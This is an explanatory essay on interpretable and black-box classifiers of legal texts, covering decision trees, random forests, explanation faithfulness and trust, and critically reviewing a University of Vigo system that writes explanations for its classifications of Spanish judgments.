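# Interpretable and black-box classifiers of legal texts, and trust in AI used by courts

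## What is a legal text classifier, and when is it interpretable?

A legal text classifier is a program that assigns a legal document to one of a fixed set of categories, such as an area of law, a court chamber or an outcome. The earliest ones applied rules that people had written. Most later ones rely on machine learning, in which a training program uses documents that people have already sorted to build a model, a procedure for sorting new ones.

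Some of these models consist of steps that a patient lawyer could read, while others consist of millions of numbers. Even when a model is readable, its supplier can show users only its answer. González-González, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues argue in *Automatic explanation of the classification of Spanish legal judgments* (2024) that most such systems are black boxes even when the model inside is interpretable, and that this may raise doubts about their trustworthiness. Their argument uses several technical terms that are easy to confuse.

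### What the classifiers do

Courts and legal publishers label judgments by area of law so that people can find them. The simplest use of a legal text classifier is to propose these labels.

A court could use a classifier to route new cases to the right chamber, a task close to filing. The French Cour de cassation, the country's highest court for civil and criminal matters, divides its cases among chambers. Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the Law Area and Decisions of French Supreme Court Cases*, trained a classifier on 126,865 of its rulings. The paper's "law area" labels are the names of the chambers (social, commercial, criminal, three civil ones and two joint formations), and the classifier picked the right one of the eight about 90% of the time.

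In litigation, each side may have to search millions of emails for every relevant document. With predictive coding, also known as technology-assisted review, lawyers mark each document in a sample as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier trained on that sample sorts the rest. *Immigration Document Classification and Automated Response Generation* (2020) lists this work, under the name e-discovery, among the main legal uses of machine learning.

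Predicting outcomes attracts the most attention and needs the most careful reading. The Supreme Court Forecasting Project, an early American attempt, used decision trees with six inputs, including the issue area, the type of petitioner and whether the lower court had ruled in a liberal or conservative direction. These inputs describe a case without using its wording, so strictly speaking the project did not classify texts. Şulea and colleagues used the text of rulings and classified about 97% of them correctly across six possible outcomes. Because a published ruling contains its own result, they deleted the outcome words, first the noun (*cassation*) and then, once they noticed that the verb also revealed the result, *casse* and *casser*. Even so, the word pairs and triples that ranked highest as predictors were stock phrases containing no facts of the case. The program was recognising decisions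 from the way judges write them up, which is much easier than forecasting them from a new case file. Researchers still struggle with this problem, and the title of *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for legal classification, includes the phrase "When the Answer Is in the Input".

### From a text to a category

Most classic models expect a fixed-length list of numbers rather than text of varying length, as scikit-learn's programming guide *Feature extraction* explains. So a program first converts each document into features, which are measurable properties of the text, usually counts of word-grams or char-grams. A word-gram is a run of one or more whole words. A char-gram is a run of characters, which may include spaces and may start or stop in the middle of a word. The Spanish char-gram "hipotec" appears in both *hipoteca* (mortgage) and *hipotecario* (mortgage-related).

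Take this invented judgment:

> The bank lent Ms Ruiz money to buy a flat, and she gave it a mortgage over the flat. She stopped paying the instalments. The bank now claims the whole debt under the loan contract. Ms Ruiz replies that the contract is unfair. The court holds the contract valid and finds that the mortgage secures the debt.

Its features include the word counts "contract" 3, "mortgage" 2, "flat" 2, "debt" 2 and "divorce" 0. A real list would have thousands of entries, nearly all zero. Single-word counts discard word order, so "the bank sued Ms Ruiz" and "Ms Ruiz sued the bank" have the same counts.

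A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about features that ends in a category. Suppose the first question is whether "mortgage" occurs more than once in a text. If it does, the next question is whether "contract" occurs more than once. If so, the category is contract law, and if not, property law. If "mortgage" does not occur more than once, the next question is whether "divorce" occurs at all. If so, the category is family law, and if not, contract law.

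The Ruiz judgment contains "mortgage" twice and "contract" three times, so the answer to both questions is yes and the tree classifies it as contract law, without reaching the "divorce" question. These two questions and their answers are the document's decision path. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that any path can be rewritten as an if-then rule. This one becomes "if 'mortgage' > 1 and 'contract' > 1, then contract law". The whole tree can be written as four such rules.

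The training program chooses the questions in a decision tree automatically. It tries many features and thresholds on the labelled judgments, keeps the question that best separates the categories, and repeats the search inside each branch until it meets a stopping condition, such as a maximum depth.

The path is a complete explanation of why the program filed the judgment under contract law. A lawyer would still find it slightly strange, because it includes nothing about who owed what or whether the contract was valid. If the judge had written "agreement" instead of "contract" in two of the three places, the count would have dropped to 1 and the program would have filed the same dispute under property law.

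One remedy for such fragility is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees by vote or average. The trees differ because each is trained on a random part of the data. Here are five trees of three questions each, with the path the Ruiz judgment takes through each one.

| Tree | Decision path | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "mortgage" > 1: yes; "contract" > 1: yes | Contract law |
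| 2 | "debt" > 0: yes; "heir" > 0: no | Contract law |
| 3 | "flat" > 1: yes; "tenant" > 0: no | Property law |
| 4 | "mortgag" > 0: yes; "instal" > 0: yes | Contract law |
| 5 | "mortgage" > 0: yes; "flat" > 0: yes | Property law |

Contract law wins by three votes to two. Because the vote is so close, changing "contract" to "agreement" would still flip the result, by changing tree 1's vote. With a hundred trees, one changed vote would rarely matter. But the reason for the answer is now spread over ten questions. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) explains that a tree's prediction can be read off a single path from top to bottom, while a forest has no such direct reason, because its output comes from a majority vote. Whether a person can still follow a forest of several hundred deep trees is in dispute.

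### Other kinds of model

Gradient boosting also uses many trees, but it builds them one after another, training each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs.

A support vector machine (SVM) treats each document as a point in space, with one coordinate per feature, and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between categories. If the boundary is flat, the SVM is linear and has one weight per feature for each category. It multiplies each count by its weight, adds the results, and chooses the category with the highest total. Şulea and colleagues used a linear SVM. SVMs with curved boundaries cannot be reduced to a simple list of weights.

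Specialists disagree about which models are interpretable. Guidotti and colleagues name decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised interpretable models, a list that does not include forests. González-González and colleagues count forests as interpretable and rate an SVM as much harder to interpret than a forest.

A neural network passes its input through layers of units, each of which adds up weighted numbers from the previous layer and passes on the result. Training sets the weights, which can number in the billions. The network forms its own features from the words and their order instead of relying on ones a developer picked, and nobody can simply read off what its own features represent.

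A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and it can classify a document from a written instruction alone. *Multi-Legal-Bench* includes a French instruction to act as an expert in classifying court decisions and give the type of court in a single word: *cassation*, *appel* or *tribunal*. *Topic Classification of Case Law Using a Large Language Model* (2024) used an LLM to sort UK cases by topic. A one-word answer includes no reasons. An LLM will also write reasons if the user asks for them, often fluent ones, but the same network generates them, and they may not match the computation that produced the category.

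### Interpretable models, explanations and black boxes

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its steps without a second tool to explain them. The three-question tree qualifies. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) say in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* that models such as decision trees need no separate explanation, provided they are small enough to comprehend.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. These methods exist mainly for models that nobody can follow directly. Some, like the widely used LIME and SHAP, score how much each feature contributed to one output. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's behavior on inputs similar to the document being classified. Other methods train a small decision tree to imitate the whole model, or identify a change in the input that would have altered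 the result. All of these explanations are separate from the model itself, which remains as hard to follow as before.

A black box here means a system whose users can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Whether a system is a black box therefore depends on what its users can see, whatever model is inside. If a registry buys the three-question tree as a sealed product that shows only its answer, such as "contract law", its clerks have a black box containing an interpretable model. A neural network with all its weights published is open to inspection but still impossible to follow.

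Researchers often use these words more loosely. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies "black box" both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that are proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is her example of a function that is proprietary but probably not complicated. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, say that researchers often use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently.

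The sociologist Jenna Burrell offered a more useful division in *How the machine thinks*, which discusses systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. She identified three sources of opacity, meaning that a system's workings are hidden from a given person or that the person cannot understand them. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code or a model file. The third lies in machine learning itself, because a procedure that uses thousands of features at once does not match the way people reason.

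Only the mismatch depends on the type of model, and the three-question tree does not have this problem. The tree can still be opaque through secrecy, if the vendor treats the questions as a trade secret and a litigant whose case went to the wrong chamber cannot obtain them. It can also be opaque through illiteracy. If the vendor hands over the file and the decisive line is "feature 4211 > 1.5", the litigant's lawyer will not understand it until someone translates it as "the word 'contract' occurs at least twice". Disclosure deals with secrecy and plain-language translation with illiteracy, but a neural network with a billion weights would stay opaque after both.

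### What makes an explanation good

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually used to make its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful.

The Ruiz judgment gives an example of each. "The word 'mortgage' occurs twice and the word 'contract' three times" is a faithful explanation of the tree's output, though many lawyers would find it a poor reason. "The dispute turns on whether the loan agreement binds the borrower" is highly plausible but unfaithful, because the tree contains no question about binding agreements. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in court. They imagine a judge who receives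 a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction.

Fidelity is a narrower, measurable quantity. It applies when the explanation can itself be run as a model, and it is the share of the original model's outputs that the explanation reproduces. For a model $f$, an explanation $E$ and $n$ documents $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

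$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of documents for which } E(x_i) = f(x_i)}{n}$$

Suppose someone explains the tree with the rule "if 'bank' occurs more than once, contract law; otherwise property law", and the rule and the tree agree on 95 of 100 judgments. The rule's fidelity is 95%, but it is unfaithful because the tree has no question about banks. The two agree only because judgments about loans tend to mention banks and contracts together. Rudin points out that an explanation can perform almost identically to a black box while using completely different features. Usage varies here as well. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness, for explanations that can simulate a model, as how closely they approximate its outputs, which this example calls fidelity.

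### Trust and whether it is warranted

In this field, trust means a person's willingness to rely on a system. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) add that trust requires risk, so someone who stands to lose nothing if the system errs is not really trusting it. They also argue that we should specify what the system is trusted to do. For example, a registry clerk who sends files to chambers based on a classifier's output, without opening them, trusts it to route files but might not trust it at all to predict who will win.

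A system is trustworthy if it can in fact be relied on, which is separate from whether people trust it. A classifier that misroutes one file in five hundred is probably trustworthy for routing even if the clerk doubts it, but one that misroutes one in five isn't, however much the clerk trusts it.

Trust in a program is warranted when the program's trustworthiness causes it, so that trust rises and falls with trustworthiness. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a program because its interface looks professional. That trust is unwarranted even if the program happens to be good, because the user would go on relying on it after its predictions got worse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) therefore distinguishes warranted trust from appropriate trust. If a clerk relies on an excellent classifier because of its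 polished interface, the clerk's trust is appropriate in degree but unwarranted.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues describe two legitimate ways to come to trust a system. People can base their trust on its results over time or on a good test, as patients do with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Or they can understand its reasoning and find that it matches their own idea of good reasoning. An interpretable model helps with the second, but only for users who have such an idea. A lay litigant with no view on how judgments should be classified gains little from reading even a very small decision tree.

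The definition also yields a test. Researchers can measure how much people trust the system, make the system worse or better without changing anything else, and measure trust again. If trust does not change, something other than the system's quality caused it.

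## Where does the claim come from, and what was built to answer it?

The claim that most legal text classifiers are black boxes "even when their models are interpretable" comes from González-González and colleagues at the University of Vigo in Spain, who published it in a journal in 2023 and posted the paper as a preprint in 2024. In response, they built a program that sorts Spanish judgments by area of law and writes a sentence explaining each choice. Nearly all of the paper describes the program. The claim appears in one line of the abstract and a short passage in the introduction, with no count of legal classifiers and no check of what their users see.

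### What the claim rests on

The introduction states the claim more broadly than the abstract, covering machine learning in law and other fields. It cites four works at that point, two beside "Decision Trees" and two beside "Random Forests". None of the four surveys legal software.

In *Black-Box Classifier Interpretation Using Decision Tree and Fuzzy Logic-Based Classifier Implementation*, Lee and Kim (2016) trained a neural network and an SVM to spot false echoes in weather radar, then trained decision trees to imitate both. The decision trees were used to explain the two black boxes, so the study isn't an example of anyone hiding a decision tree.

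*treeheatr* (Le and Moore, 2020) presents a software package that draws a single decision tree with a colored chart of the data underneath. Its example predicts which of 351 COVID-19 patients in Wuhan survived. Le and Moore complain that existing drawing software leaves out useful information, but their complaint is about pictures of trees and concerns people who already have the tree. They also warn that a tree becomes harder to interpret as the number of features grows, and the Vigo classifiers have about 30,000 features each.

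The two works cited for random forests are a bigger problem because neither treats forests as interpretable. In their survey of explanation methods, Guidotti and colleagues list random forests among the black boxes that such methods try to open, and say forests are generally hard to understand. They mention the court tool COMPAS only as an example of bias. Hatwell, Gaber and Azad (2020), in *Ada-WHIPS*, studied medical data and AdaBoost, which combines many small trees by weighted vote. They call AdaBoost a typical black box because hundreds or thousands of trees vote on each answer. A random forest also combines the votes of many trees, which are usually deeper.

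González-González and colleagues may have meant these citations only as pointers to research on reading trees, which would be reasonable, but then nothing supports the word "most". The disagreement over forests also affects the argument. If a forest of a thousand trees is already a black box, a supplier who shows only its answer isn't hiding an interpretable model, and the complaint applies only to single trees, short rule lists and other small models.

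The same group came closer to a count in an earlier study, *Explainable Machine Learning multi-label classification of Spanish legal judgements* (De Arriba-Pérez, García-Méndez and colleagues, 2024; first published in 2022), which compared its system with three earlier ones that assign several labels to each judgment. None of the three explained its answers. Two were neural networks, so at most one, a Hungarian system with 173,892 documents, could be a case of an interpretable model delivered as a black box. The 2023 paper's literature review mentions a better test case, a 2001 comparison of methods for sorting documents from the legal database Westlaw. Two of those methods produce readable if-then rules, but the review does not report whether anyone showed the rules to users.

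Predictive coding provides some more direct support for the claim. According to *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019), lawyers sometimes regard text classification as a "black box" because they get very little information about why a program marked a document as relevant. This describes what users see, but doesn't show whether the model itself was interpretable.

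This line of work also casts doubt on another claim in the Vigo abstract, that the Vigo study is the first to make the decisions of legal text classifiers understandable to end users. Chhatwal and Keeling (2019), in *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, had already proposed methods that point lawyers to the passages that make a document relevant. Later in the paper, González-González and colleagues limit the claim to Spanish legal texts and explanations in natural language, with their own earlier study as the one exception, and this narrower claim may well be right.

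### What the classifiers read

The company E4Legal Analytics supplied 96,163 Spanish judgments under a joint research project. A legal expert had already given each one a main law category and up to two alternatives. About 60% have only a main category, 33% have one alternative and 8% have two. The expert assigned these labels for filing rather than for the experiment.

Spanish judgments also belong to a jurisdiction, a broad branch of the court system such as criminal, commercial or social (employment and social security). The data source records the jurisdiction, so the program only chooses among the categories inside it. Two of the eight jurisdictions in the data, constitutional and tax, contain a single category each, so only the other six need a classifier. The data set has 42 categories in all, but each classifier chooses among far fewer. The one for criminal law has nine options, and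 the one for the mixed civil and commercial jurisdiction has two.

Each classifier reads a judgment's header and the section in which the court sets out the law it applied, about 2,400 words on average. The facts and the decision were left out because they carry less information about the category. This makes sense for filing, but the program reads the text after a judge has named the relevant law, so its results are weak evidence of how it would sort a new claim.

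The program removes accents and very common words, then reduces the remaining words to their dictionary forms. This is why *cláusula abusiva* (unfair term) appears in the explanations as the ungrammatical "clausula abusivo". It counts single words, pairs of adjacent words, and char-grams of three to seven characters as features, and keeps only those that occur in 5% to 50% of the judgments. A chi-squared test then scores how closely each remaining feature is associated with particular categories, and the program keeps the top fifth. This leaves between 27,923 features (for social law) and 36,440 (for commercial law).

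Many of these features are near-copies of one another. The word *hipotecario* (mortgage-related) has eleven letters and so contains 35 char-grams of the permitted lengths, such as "hip" and "otecari". The values of those that pass the filters rise and fall together. One tree may test for "hipotec" and another for "ecario", but both are mostly detecting references to mortgages. Such fragments help a classifier handle variations in word endings and spelling, but someone has to turn them back into words before a lawyer can read them.

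### How accurate they are

González-González and colleagues trained a single decision tree, a linear SVM, a random forest and a gradient boosting model for each jurisdiction. The best settings for the forests ranged from 200 to 2,000 trees. Before training, they removed some judgments from very large categories and dropped categories with fewer than 50 judgments. In commercial law, their rule cuts 11,522 contract judgments to 2,000. They then held back a fifth of the remaining judgments for testing.

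Under strict scoring, they counted an answer as right only if it matched the main label; under lenient scoring, they also accepted either alternative. Each cell below gives strict then lenient accuracy, in percent.

| Jurisdiction (categories) | Single tree | SVM | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative (8) | 74.19 / 81.57 | 85.34 / 92.82 | 86.84 / 93.19 | 89.42 / 95.15 |
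| Civil (6) | 76.52 / 85.20 | 87.19 / 94.97 | 85.28 / 93.39 | 89.25 / 94.97 |
| Civil/commercial (2) | 95.28 / 97.85 | 96.72 / 98.56 | 97.33 / 98.46 | 96.62 / 97.85 |
| Commercial (3) | 87.71 / 94.87 | 89.42 / 96.89 | 94.25 / 99.22 | 93.78 / 98.29 |
| Criminal (9) | 56.77 / 70.30 | 76.50 / 88.75 | 78.10 / 87.83 | 82.31 / 91.43 |
| Social (4) | 72.74 / 85.32 | 79.19 / 90.81 | 85.00 / 96.94 | 86.45 / 96.94 |

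According to the abstract, accuracy is "well above 90%". For the forest, the model the program explains, that is true in five of the six jurisdictions under lenient scoring. On the main label, the forest exceeds 90% only in the two jurisdictions with the fewest categories.

Lenient scoring is defensible because a dispute over a mortgage can belong to both contract and property law, and a program should not lose marks for choosing either. But it makes the test much easier. In the civil/commercial jurisdiction, which has only two categories, any answer counts as correct for a judgment that carries both labels.

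A further test used judgments in roughly their natural proportions. The forest again passed 90% on the main label only in the civil/commercial and commercial jurisdictions. The commercial score of 96.89% is less impressive than it looks, because about 90% of the commercial judgments in the data are contract cases. A program that always answered "contract law" would get about nine in ten right.

The gap between the single tree and the forest matters most to the argument, because the single tree, if small, is the only one of the four models that everyone agrees is interpretable. The paper's text describes this gap as "as large as 13%" for criminal law, but its results are 56.77% for the tree and 78.10% for the forest, a gap of about 21 points on the main label. Under lenient scoring the gap is about 18 points. In the test on natural proportions, the two gaps are 19 and 17 points. The text therefore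 understates the gap for criminal law, possibly because it names the wrong jurisdiction. The closest match to 13 is administrative law, at 12.65 points.

However, the study's settings restricted the single tree. They allowed it at most eight levels of questions, and the training program had to pick each question from a new random subset of the features. For criminal law, each subset had 178 features, the square root of the full 31,816. Random subsets are usual in a forest, where they help to make the trees differ, but a single tree doesn't benefit from this and mostly just loses good questions. It would probably have done better with a free choice of features, though the study cannot show by how much.

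Gradient boosting beat the forest on the main label in four of the six jurisdictions, by about four points in civil and criminal law. But the six boosted models took about seven and a half hours of computing time in total, compared with twelve and a half minutes for the six forests. The authors chose to explain the forest because it was nearly as accurate as boosting, ran quickly and suited their method. They rated the linear SVM as harder to interpret, although Guidotti and colleagues accept that type of model as interpretable.

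### From a decision path to a sentence

The program's explanations come from the forest's own trees. Suppose a borrower sues a bank over the terms of a mortgage loan, and the civil/commercial classifier has to choose between contract law and property law. One tree might take the judgment down the following path (the path and its numbers are invented).

| Question | Count in the judgment | Answer |
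|---|---|---|
| "hipotec" > 3 | 9 | yes |
| "finca" > 5 (*finca*: plot of land, property) | 1 | no |
| "clausula abusivo" > 0 | 2 | yes |

The path ends in contract law. The program gets from there to a sentence in the following way.

It first collects only the features on the path where the answer was yes, meaning that the judgment contained more of the feature than the threshold. Here it keeps "hipotec" and "clausula abusivo" and discards "finca" and the numbers 3 and 0.

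Next the program rebuilds words from fragments. It discards any fragment shorter than four characters. It replaces each of the others with the longest word or word pair in its list of collected features that contains the fragment, or, if there is none, with the longest fragment that contains it. "Hipotec" becomes *hipotecario*, as does "ecario" in the paper's own example. The program then adds the fragment's frequency to that of the rebuilt term.

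It then pools the rebuilt terms from the trained trees into one list for each category in each jurisdiction, with the most frequent terms at the top. The paper calls this list a bag. *Hipotecario* goes into the contract-law bag of the civil/commercial jurisdiction.

A lawyer at E4Legal Analytics looked through the 50 most frequent terms in each category and picked the ones that seemed relevant to her. Her picks for each category form its dictionary.

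Finally, the program fills in a template that reads roughly, in English, "the classification of this judgment in contract law can be explained by the relevant terms 'hipotecario' and 'clausula abusivo'". The terms are those from the category's bag that could have led to the classification. The program lists terms from the lawyer's dictionary first, as relevant legal terms, and then the rest as "other terms taken into account".

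### What the sentence leaves out

A clerk can't repeat the classification from the finished sentence. It omits the thresholds, so the clerk doesn't know whether one mention of a mortgage would have been enough. It also omits the question about "finca", although in the invented path a judgment with six mentions of that word would have taken a different branch. And it omits the vote, so the clerk can't tell whether the forest chose contract law by 1,900 trees to 100 or by 1,001 to 999.

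In the paper's description of the method, *hipotecario* goes into the bag for contract law. But in a published explanation for a real judgment from the same jurisdiction, number 18639, the program's answer is property law, and the terms it lists include "hipotecario", "hipotecaria", "garantia hipotecario" (mortgage guarantee), "prestamo" (loan) and "clausula abusivo". Contract law and property law are the only two categories in that jurisdiction, so the same word helps to explain either answer. A reader who wants to know why this mortgage dispute went under property law learns almost nothing. The information that separated the two categories was probably in the counts and the missing words, which the method throws away.

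Rebuilding words from fragments adds its own errors. The fragment "ecario" also occurs in *precario*, a Spanish legal term for occupying a property without title or rent, which comes up in eviction cases. A tree that tests for "ecario" counts both words, but according to the paper, the explanation shows *hipotecario*. The rule of taking the longest match can also assign a fragment's frequency to a more specific phrase. If "garantia hipotecario" is on the list, "hipotec" should be replaced by that phrase, even though the tree tested only for those seven letters. Some translation back into words is unavoidable, but the result is a guess at what a fragment stood for, though usually a sensible one.

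An explanation of a group of trees can keep some of this information. Hatwell and colleagues, whom the Vigo paper cites, designed a method that also starts from the path a case takes through each tree. It keeps only the paths that agree with the final vote, splits them into single conditions, weights the conditions and builds one short rule from the most important. It then checks the rule against past data. In one example, the model classifies a foetal heart recording as normal, and the rule has three conditions, each setting a maximum for a reading. The rule applied to 60% of past recordings, and 98.2% of those were normal, compared with 79% of all recordings. The method also reports how far the 98.2% would fall if the patient failed any one condition.

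All three of those conditions are of the "no more than" type. The Vigo procedure keeps only "more than" conditions, so it would have deleted all three, leaving nothing to report.

For the mortgage dispute, such a rule might classify a judgment as contract law if "hipotecario" appears more than three times and "finca" no more than five times, and be correct for 94% of the past judgments that fit those conditions. A lawyer could check the counts with a search function and see what would have changed the answer. Hatwell and colleagues tested their method on nine medical data sets, not on text, so it might produce less tidy rules from 30,000 overlapping word counts. Still, it shows that the Vigo designers chose to leave out thresholds and absent terms, and that tree models did not require this.

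### The group's earlier system

The Vigo group's previous program gave its users more information. De Arriba-Pérez and colleagues worked with 106,806 judgments from the same company. Each judgment could have up to three labels, and each label named a branch of law and three increasingly specific categories, for example commercial law, contracts, banking and financial markets, banking law. The program counted only whole words and word pairs, not fragments, so it did not have to rebuild words from them. It ended up with 1,928 words and word pairs, plus facts about the case such as the court and the type of appeal.

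This task was harder, and the scores were lower. The forest got the full set of labels exactly right for 62% of judgments, against 45% for a single tree. About 85% of the labels the forest assigned were correct, and it found 75% of the labels that applied.

Its explanation of an employment judgment lists the court, the type of case and the outcome, and gives the decision "a confidence of 88%". That figure is the average of the probabilities that the individual trees gave to the answer, so it partly makes up for the missing vote. Six terms follow with numerical weights, led by "Estatuto Trabajadores" (the Workers' Statute, Spain's main employment law) at 0.076. The program can also draw part of a tree with its thresholds. In the published drawing, one route to a tax-law label requires "actividad laboral" (work activity) to be absent from the text. The later system drops conditions of this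 kind.

The weights in that explanation come from LIME, a post hoc method that needs no access to the trees and would work the same way on a neural network. Yet the paper says that its explanations exploit the model's intrinsic interpretability. If people could follow a 200-tree forest, they wouldn't need LIME to find out which words mattered, so the group's use of it suggests that people can't follow the forest in practice.

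The 2023 system replaced LIME with terms taken directly from the decision paths, a step toward reporting what the model did, but it dropped the confidence figure and the weights. The two papers sort different data into different categories, so their accuracy figures don't show whether adding fragments was worthwhile.

### What the lawyer checked

The abstract of the 2023 paper states that "legal experts have validated our solution". The body describes one lawyer, employed by E4Legal Analytics, which supplied the data and helped fund the research. The paper discloses the funding, and the authors declare no competing interests.

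For each of the 50 most frequent terms in a category, the lawyer answered two questions: whether the term was relevant in legal texts, and whether it was relevant to that category in that jurisdiction. Her approval rate on each question ranged from 74% to 100%, depending on the category. On the second question it reached 90% in 25 of the 32 categories. The other seven have fewer than 700 judgments each. The lowest, prison law within the criminal jurisdiction, has 75. This pattern is plausible, since a model trained on few examples will pick up more accidental words.

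For example, in the category of social security law within the administrative jurisdiction, the lawyer approved "seguridad social", "incapacidad" (incapacity) and "trabajador" (worker), as well as general words such as "personal", "provincial" and "actividad". She rejected "eral se" and "l segur" as meaningless, and also "refundido" (consolidated), which the authors call a rather general adjective. However, the official name of Spain's social security statute is the *texto refundido de la Ley General de la Seguridad Social*. When the small words are removed, "general seguridad" contains both rejected fragments. All three rejected terms were therefore probably traces of the most relevant law in the category, as the authors noticed for "l segur".

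So the lawyer's answers measure the plausibility of the terms, not their faithfulness. Nobody asked her about terms that the trees had not used, so there is no way to tell whether 90% is high. A lawyer would presumably also have approved most of the 50 most typical words in a set of divorce judgments. She also saw the terms as lists, apart from any particular judgment, so she did not assess whether a given sentence was a good reason for a given classification.

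Her dictionary shapes the explanations users read. In the published explanation of an employment judgment, the "relevant legal terms" are "ordinario" (ordinary), "reclamacion" (claim), "medida" (measure) and "estatuto" (statute). "Estatuto trabajadores", the name of the employment law, comes in the second group because it was not frequent enough to reach the lawyer's list. The order of the terms reflects the dictionary, not how much each one counted in the vote.

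### Whether it increased trust

González-González and colleagues conclude that their explanations increase "the trustworthiness of the results to human operators", but they did not test this. No clerk, lawyer or litigant used the program both with and without the explanations, and nobody asked users how much they would rely on it. The researchers base their claim that non-experts find the explanations easy to understand on their own reading of six examples.

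The word "trustworthy" is also a problem. A sentence that the program writes after the forest has voted cannot make the vote more accurate, so it cannot make the classifier itself more trustworthy. It could still give users a quick idea of what a judgment is about, and according to the paper it gives a legal expert "a clear first impression about the contents". The six examples support this, since anyone who reads "pension", "progenitor" (parent), "hijo" (child) and "matrimonial" will guess family law. But a good list of keywords would do the same job without any connection to the classifier.

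The other way, and the one that matters for trust, would be to help users catch mistakes. The forest gets the main label wrong for about one criminal judgment in five. When it does, the program fills in the same template with terms from the wrong category's bag. A lawyer has already approved most of those terms as relevant to that category. The study did not test whether readers could tell the resulting sentences from the ones that accompany correct answers.

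## Can a person really follow a decision tree or a random forest?

People who complain that suppliers hide interpretable models assume that users could follow the models if they saw them. Researchers mostly accept this for single trees and disagree about forests, but rarely explain what following a model involves. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three things people mean by it, namely simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency, and a model can have one without the others.

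### Lipton's criteria at realistic sizes

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. For decision trees, Lipton distinguishes the size of the whole tree from the length of one path. A tree with eight levels can have 255 questions, but one judgment meets at most eight of them. A clerk can therefore find out why a judgment was classified under contract law by looking up at most eight counts, which takes less than a minute, but an auditor checking the whole tree for odd behaviour has to read all 255 questions.

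Following a single judgment through a forest takes a lot of work. The Vigo forests had 200 to 2,000 trees, each with up to 100 levels. The illustrative table below assumes that the clerk already has a list of the counts, takes five seconds per question and answers 15 questions in a typical tree. The 15 is a guess. A perfectly balanced tree needs 11 levels to separate 2,000 judgments, and I chose a higher number because real trees are lopsided.

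| Model | Questions for one judgment | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| One tree, 8 levels | up to 8 | 40 seconds |
| 200 trees, 15 questions each | 3,000 | about 4 hours |
| 2,000 trees, 15 questions each | 30,000 | about 42 hours |
| 2,000 trees, all paths at the 100-level limit | 200,000 | about 278 hours |

After 42 hours, the clerk would have the right answer and a count of the votes, but no short explanation of why the trees voted as they did.

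Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Testing whether "contract" occurs more than once has an intuitive meaning, but testing whether "ecario" occurs more than twice is harder to interpret, because the fragment belongs to two unrelated legal terms, *hipotecario* and *precario*. Lipton points out that this criterion rules out some models with highly engineered or anonymous features. A tree over whole words meets it much better than a tree over 30,000 overlapping character fragments, which probably fails, at least until someone translates the fragments.

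Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Lipton's example is the linear model, whose training provably ends in a unique solution. Training a decision tree is easy to describe, but a forest adds random choices of documents and features. A second run with different random numbers produces different trees, so a person who understands each step may still be unable to predict the result.

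Lipton concludes that decision trees, linear models and rule systems are not intrinsically interpretable. A deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) treats standard decision trees as simulatable only when their depth is limited. Lipton also remarks that humans meet none of the three criteria, which is a reason to be cautious about requiring a filing program to meet all of them.

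### Conditions that make no difference

Even a path of three questions can mislead. Take an invented tree that sorts judgments into contract law and property law:

1. Does "loan" occur? If not, property law. If so, go to question 2.
2. Does "tenant" occur? If not, contract law. If so, go to question 3.
3. Does "clause" occur? If so, contract law. If not, property law.

A judgment containing all three words ends up under contract law, and its decision path is "loan: yes; tenant: yes; clause: yes". "Loan" and "clause" together guarantee this result, whether or not "tenant" appears. Without "tenant", the judgment would have gone to contract law one question earlier. A reader of the path would still naturally think that "tenant" counted in favor of contract law. The Vigo program would also have listed it among the terms that explain the choice, because the program collects every condition with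 a "yes" answer.

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) analyze a tree of the same shape. It uses a text's length, its author and whether it starts a new thread to predict whether someone will read or skip it. They look for a sufficient reason, which is a set of features $S$ whose values in the document $x$ guarantee the model's answer $f(x)$, whatever values the other features take.

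$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S$$

A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any condition would make it insufficient. Izza and colleagues call a path redundant if it contains conditions beyond those in a minimal reason.

Redundant paths are very common. Izza and colleagues trained trees on public data sets with two programs. On average, 47% of the paths in a tree from one program were redundant, compared with 32% for the other, which aims to produce interpretable trees. Most of its trees had at most six levels, and allowing more levels usually increased the share of redundant paths. The Vigo trees could have up to eight levels. In one much deeper tree, five or six features were enough to explain a path with 40 conditions. Izza and colleagues also list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, all of which had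 at least one redundant path.

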